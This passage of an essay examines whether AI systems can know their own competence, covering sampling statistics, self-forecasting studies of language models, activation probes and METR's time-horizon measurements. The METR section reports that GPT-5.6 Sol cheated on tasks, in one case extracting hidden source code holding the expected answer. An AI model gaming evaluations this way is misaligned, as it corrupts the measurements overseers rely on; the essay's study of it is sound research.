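Competence is a system's disposition to succeed at a stated rate on a class of inputs, including inputs it has not encountered. To make a claim of competence precise, one has to specify which inputs belong to the class, how often each kind occurs, what counts as success and what rate is high enough.

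Suppose a program that repairs faults in a company's accounting software counts as competent if it can repair at least 80% of the faults that customers report. The program keeps a log of its last 100 repairs, 83 of them successful. It can read the log exactly, so the condition "the log shows at least 80 successes" can be luminous. But the log doesn't establish whether the program is competent, because the last 100 faults may have been unusually easy.

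The program is competent now, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. But anyone who calls the program competent is predicting what it would do with reports that nobody has written yet.

If the class of inputs is small, a machine can try every input instead of predicting how often a system will succeed. For example, a small neural network that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs. A machine could run the network on every pair, compare each answer with that of an ordinary multiplying circuit, and count the matches. If 65,000 match, the success rate is exactly 65,000/65,536, or about 99.2%. On working hardware, "the network multiplies at least 99% of pairs correctly" can then be luminous, like the condition about the mean of the 1,000 registers. This method does not work for the accounting program, because nobody can list next year's faults.

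### Rehearsing the task

A deterministic system can find out what it would output for a particular input by running itself on that input. If the hardware, the software and the order of the arithmetic stay the same, the trial run and the real run produce identical bits.

Rehearsing a task takes as much computing as doing it. If a repair takes an hour to compute, so does the forecast, and by then the program has already worked out the repair. Rehearsing can still be useful when mistakes would be serious, because the program can try a repair on a copy of the software before it changes the original. This works only if the copy behaves like the original. A repair that depends on a bank's server or a customer's reply may turn out differently the second time.

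Some forecasts take less computation than rehearsal. For example, one can find the last digit of 4,817 × 2,963 by multiplying just 7 by 3. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes training a second model to predict a summary of a language model's activations while it answers, using only the language model's activations while it reads the prompt. The second model's prediction is an estimate, so it lacks the exactness that made rehearsal attractive.

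An exact rehearsal also shows only what the output will be, not whether it is correct. A model that gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened will give 1932 every time it repeats the calculation, and it needs a reliable record of the opening to check the date. For some tasks, the machine can check the output itself. If it rehearses the guest-list puzzle and produces a list, it can quickly test the list against all 1,200 rules and know whether it has succeeded. If it concludes that no list works, there may be no quick way to check that conclusion.

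### A forecast that the system reads

Some systems are impossible to predict if they have access to the prediction. Suppose that a program F predicts whether a system D will output 0 or 1, and that D reads the prediction and outputs the other digit. F will always be wrong, even if it has D's complete source code and any amount of computing time.

An observer can still forecast D's output correctly if she keeps the forecast from D, but D always has access to its own forecast. If D tries to forecast its output by running a copy of itself, that copy must run another copy to get its own forecast, and so on, so none of them ever produces an output. Turing's proof about programs that run forever uses a similar construction.

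An ordinary agent can make its own forecasts wrong even if nobody built it to contradict them. Suppose an agent repairs 90% of faults if it tests its work and 70% if it does not, and skips the tests whenever it forecasts a success rate of at least 80%. If it forecasts 80% or more, it skips the tests and repairs 70%, and if it forecasts less, it runs the tests and repairs 90%, so no forecast can be right.

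The sharp threshold causes this problem. Suppose the agent instead skips the tests more and more often as its forecast rises, from never at 70% to always at 90%. If it forecasts 80%, it skips half the tests, and its success rate is 80%. An accurate forecast always exists if the success rate varies continuously with the forecast, for much the same reason that some starting position must leave Lamport's donkey halfway between the bales.

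### Counting successes

A system that cannot try every input can try a random sample. Suppose it makes 300 attempts without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup>,

which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. A clean run of 300 therefore rules out failure rates of 1% or more at roughly the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

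Distinguishing two similar success rates is harder. If a system's true success rate is p, the rate measured in n independent trials has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a success rate of 80%, 1,600 trials give a standard error of one percentage point, so 78% is two standard errors away. The number of trials grows quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Difference from 80% | Trials needed for two standard errors |
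|---|---|
| 10 points | 64 |
| 5 points | 256 |
| 2 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 6,400 |
| 0.1 points | 640,000 |

The condition "it succeeds at least 80% of the time" therefore has a margin for error much like the overheating chip's. Suppose a system makes 1,600 attempts and records itself as competent if it succeeds in at least 80% of them. If its actual success rate is 81%, it will fail to record its competence about 15% of the time, and its true records of competence will be unsafe.

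This arithmetic assumes that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the claim is about. Success can vary greatly from one kind of input to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working without help on the company's research tasks succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. As with CoinRun, the overall rate depends on the mix of tasks or levels. It would be 57% with equal numbers of monitoring and launching tasks, but 44% with four launching tasks for every monitoring task.

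A record can also go out of date. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Rare inputs are a further problem. If a network fails only when the 30-input unit described earlier fires, its success rate on random inputs is almost perfect. But an attacker who can read the weights could choose the one bad input every time, which would reduce the success rate to zero.

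### How well models forecast their own success

A language model might know more about its abilities than its past attempts show. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they knew the answer. The models predicted well on familiar kinds of question but assigned less accurate probabilities on new kinds of task.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They compared each model with a second model trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage could come from other differences between the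 two models, such as their training data. Predicting behaviour is also easier than predicting success, since a model could correctly predict that it will answer "1932" without knowing whether 1932 is right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about specific topics and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. Every model tested showed some grasp of how much it knew, provided it was large enough.

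Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of solving each one in a single attempt. The models then attempted the tasks in a separate step. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave higher probabilities, on average, to tasks they could solve than to tasks they could not. Newer and larger models were not generally better at distinguishing the two kinds of task, but the Claude models did improve as they became more capable.

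Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning for this test because a model could otherwise have worked through the task in its reasoning and reported how it went, instead of predicting how it would do.

The next experiment tested whether models learn from experience. A model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. An accepted contract earned a dollar if the code worked and cost a dollar if it did not. Half of the contracts were within the model's abilities, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. Each model did this 512 times, with a different sequence of solvable and unsolvable contracts each time.

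All the models kept overestimating their chances, despite seeing their earlier failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed which contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. It turned down the contracts it rated lowest, and more of these would have failed than succeeded.

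Two features of the design affect what these results show about self-knowledge. The models received feedback only on the contracts they accepted, not on whether they had been right to decline others. Barkan and colleagues also used only tasks that either all or none of the models in their original set had solved. This excluded tasks that only some models could solve, which are likely to include many of the hardest to forecast.

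The models' decisions matched their forecasts well. At each level of profit, a model accepted nearly all contracts above some chance of success, as it estimated it, and declined nearly all those below. But the stakes never changed, so this is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that models do not adjust properly when the penalty for a mistake rises.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks, using software tools up to 70 times per task, and estimated their chance of success after every step. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their confidence rose even on tasks they eventually failed, though more slowly than on tasks where they eventually succeeded. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

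Barkan and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better. Barkan and colleagues also cite a study by Cash and others in which language models were usually at least as good as people at distinguishing questions they would get right from those they would get wrong.

### Predicting success from activations

A model's activations may contain a better forecast than the one it gives in words. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple formula they fit to predict something else from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

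In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations after it had read a question but before it began to answer. They trained linear probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, including on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' own stated forecasts.

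*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied the method to 444 programming tasks. The probe used 2,560 activations from the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Given one task the model would solve and one it would not, the probe ranked them correctly 88.1% of the time. Longer prompts may describe harder tasks, but prompt length alone gave the correct ranking only 65.7% of the time.

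Long reasoning makes success harder to predict with linear probes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), these probes ranked only 64% of pairs correctly for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting. A more complex probe ranked 76% correctly, so the activations contained some information about success that a linear probe could not use.

A probe's forecast may not be the model's own, because researchers fit the probe to a record of which answers were right, and the model may never use the combination of activations that the probe picks out. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that "I don't know" answers correlated strongly with the probe's score, which is some evidence that models do use it. But the probes were more accurate than the models' stated forecasts, so the models were not reporting everything that their activations revealed about their chances of answering correctly.

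Developers could let a model read its probe's score exactly. The score would be a proxy for the chance of success, with the same weakness as the proxies for confidence. At 88.1%, the probe ranks about one pair in eight in the wrong order, and it may do worse on tasks unlike those used to fit it.

### How uncertain outside measurers are

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a well-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, runs an agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon would probably succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

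For recent models, the estimates are very uncertain:

| Model and scoring | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attempts with cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

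The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR warns that its tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

One reason for the wide intervals is a shortage of long tasks. In a March analysis, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and found that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other times. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that the best models now solve so many of the tasks that it is hard to tell how much further their abilities go. A METR researcher quoted by Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

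Running every task six times adds less information than one might expect. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always fails at a task, we learn almost nothing from the last five attempts about how it would do on other tasks. About 1,000 runs on a couple of hundred tasks are therefore much less informative than 1,000 runs that are each on a different task.

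The three results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same set of runs but differ in how they score cheating. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. Even if the model had a perfect record of everything it did, that record would not determine its time horizon until somebody decided how to score the cheating.

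Critics also question whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them and that none requires working with other agents. He also argues that METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from METR's results greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge the overall quality of their work.

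METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design evaluations of AI for METR's staff, who did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. A model that inferred its general research ability from its success at coding would have overestimated that ability.

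### Margins and the future

Not knowing whether the next attempt will succeed is different from not knowing the success rate, and a machine can have either kind of uncertainty without the other. The distinction matters because one could otherwise object that a machine is unsure how it will perform only because nobody knows the future, and that this has little to do with margins for error.

The machine that tested its network on every pair of 8-bit numbers knows the network's success rate exactly. But if a user is about to enter a random pair, the machine doesn't know whether it will be one of the 536 pairs that the network gets wrong. If the accounting program has rehearsed and checked tomorrow's repair on an exact copy of the software, it may know that the repair will work without knowing whether its overall success rate is 79% or 81%.

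With a margin for error, whether a program can know that it meets a standard also depends on how far its true success rate is above that standard. After 1,600 trials, a program with a true rate of 90% can know that it meets a standard of 80%, but a program with a true rate of 81% cannot. The first program can know this even though it cannot tell which of its next ten repairs will fail. Even for that program, there is a small chance that a random sample is badly misleading. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio asked, in a case about falling marbles, whether such a small chance destroys knowledge.

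A change in the inputs, like a soft error, can be a threat at any distance from the boundary. Suppose the accounting program repairs 95% of this year's faults, but the company then rewrites its software in another programming language and the rate falls to 30%. Its 15-point margin above the standard did not protect the program, and more trials on the old software would not have helped.

Whether the program can know its competence beforehand depends on how easily such a change could happen. If the company was seriously considering the new language, the program's belief that it can repair at least 80% of future faults could easily have been false. If nobody had thought of changing languages, the possibility may be too remote to matter. Two copies of the program with the same code and test results could therefore differ in what they know, because one of them is used by a company that is about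 to change its software.

The program could limit its claim to faults like this year's. The company's plans would then be irrelevant, but the margin for error from sampling would remain. The program could remove that margin by limiting the claim further, to a fixed list of 1,000 faults, and rehearsing and checking every repair. "I can repair at least 800 of these 1,000 faults" could then be luminous, but the company could not learn from it whether the program can repair the next fault that a customer reports.
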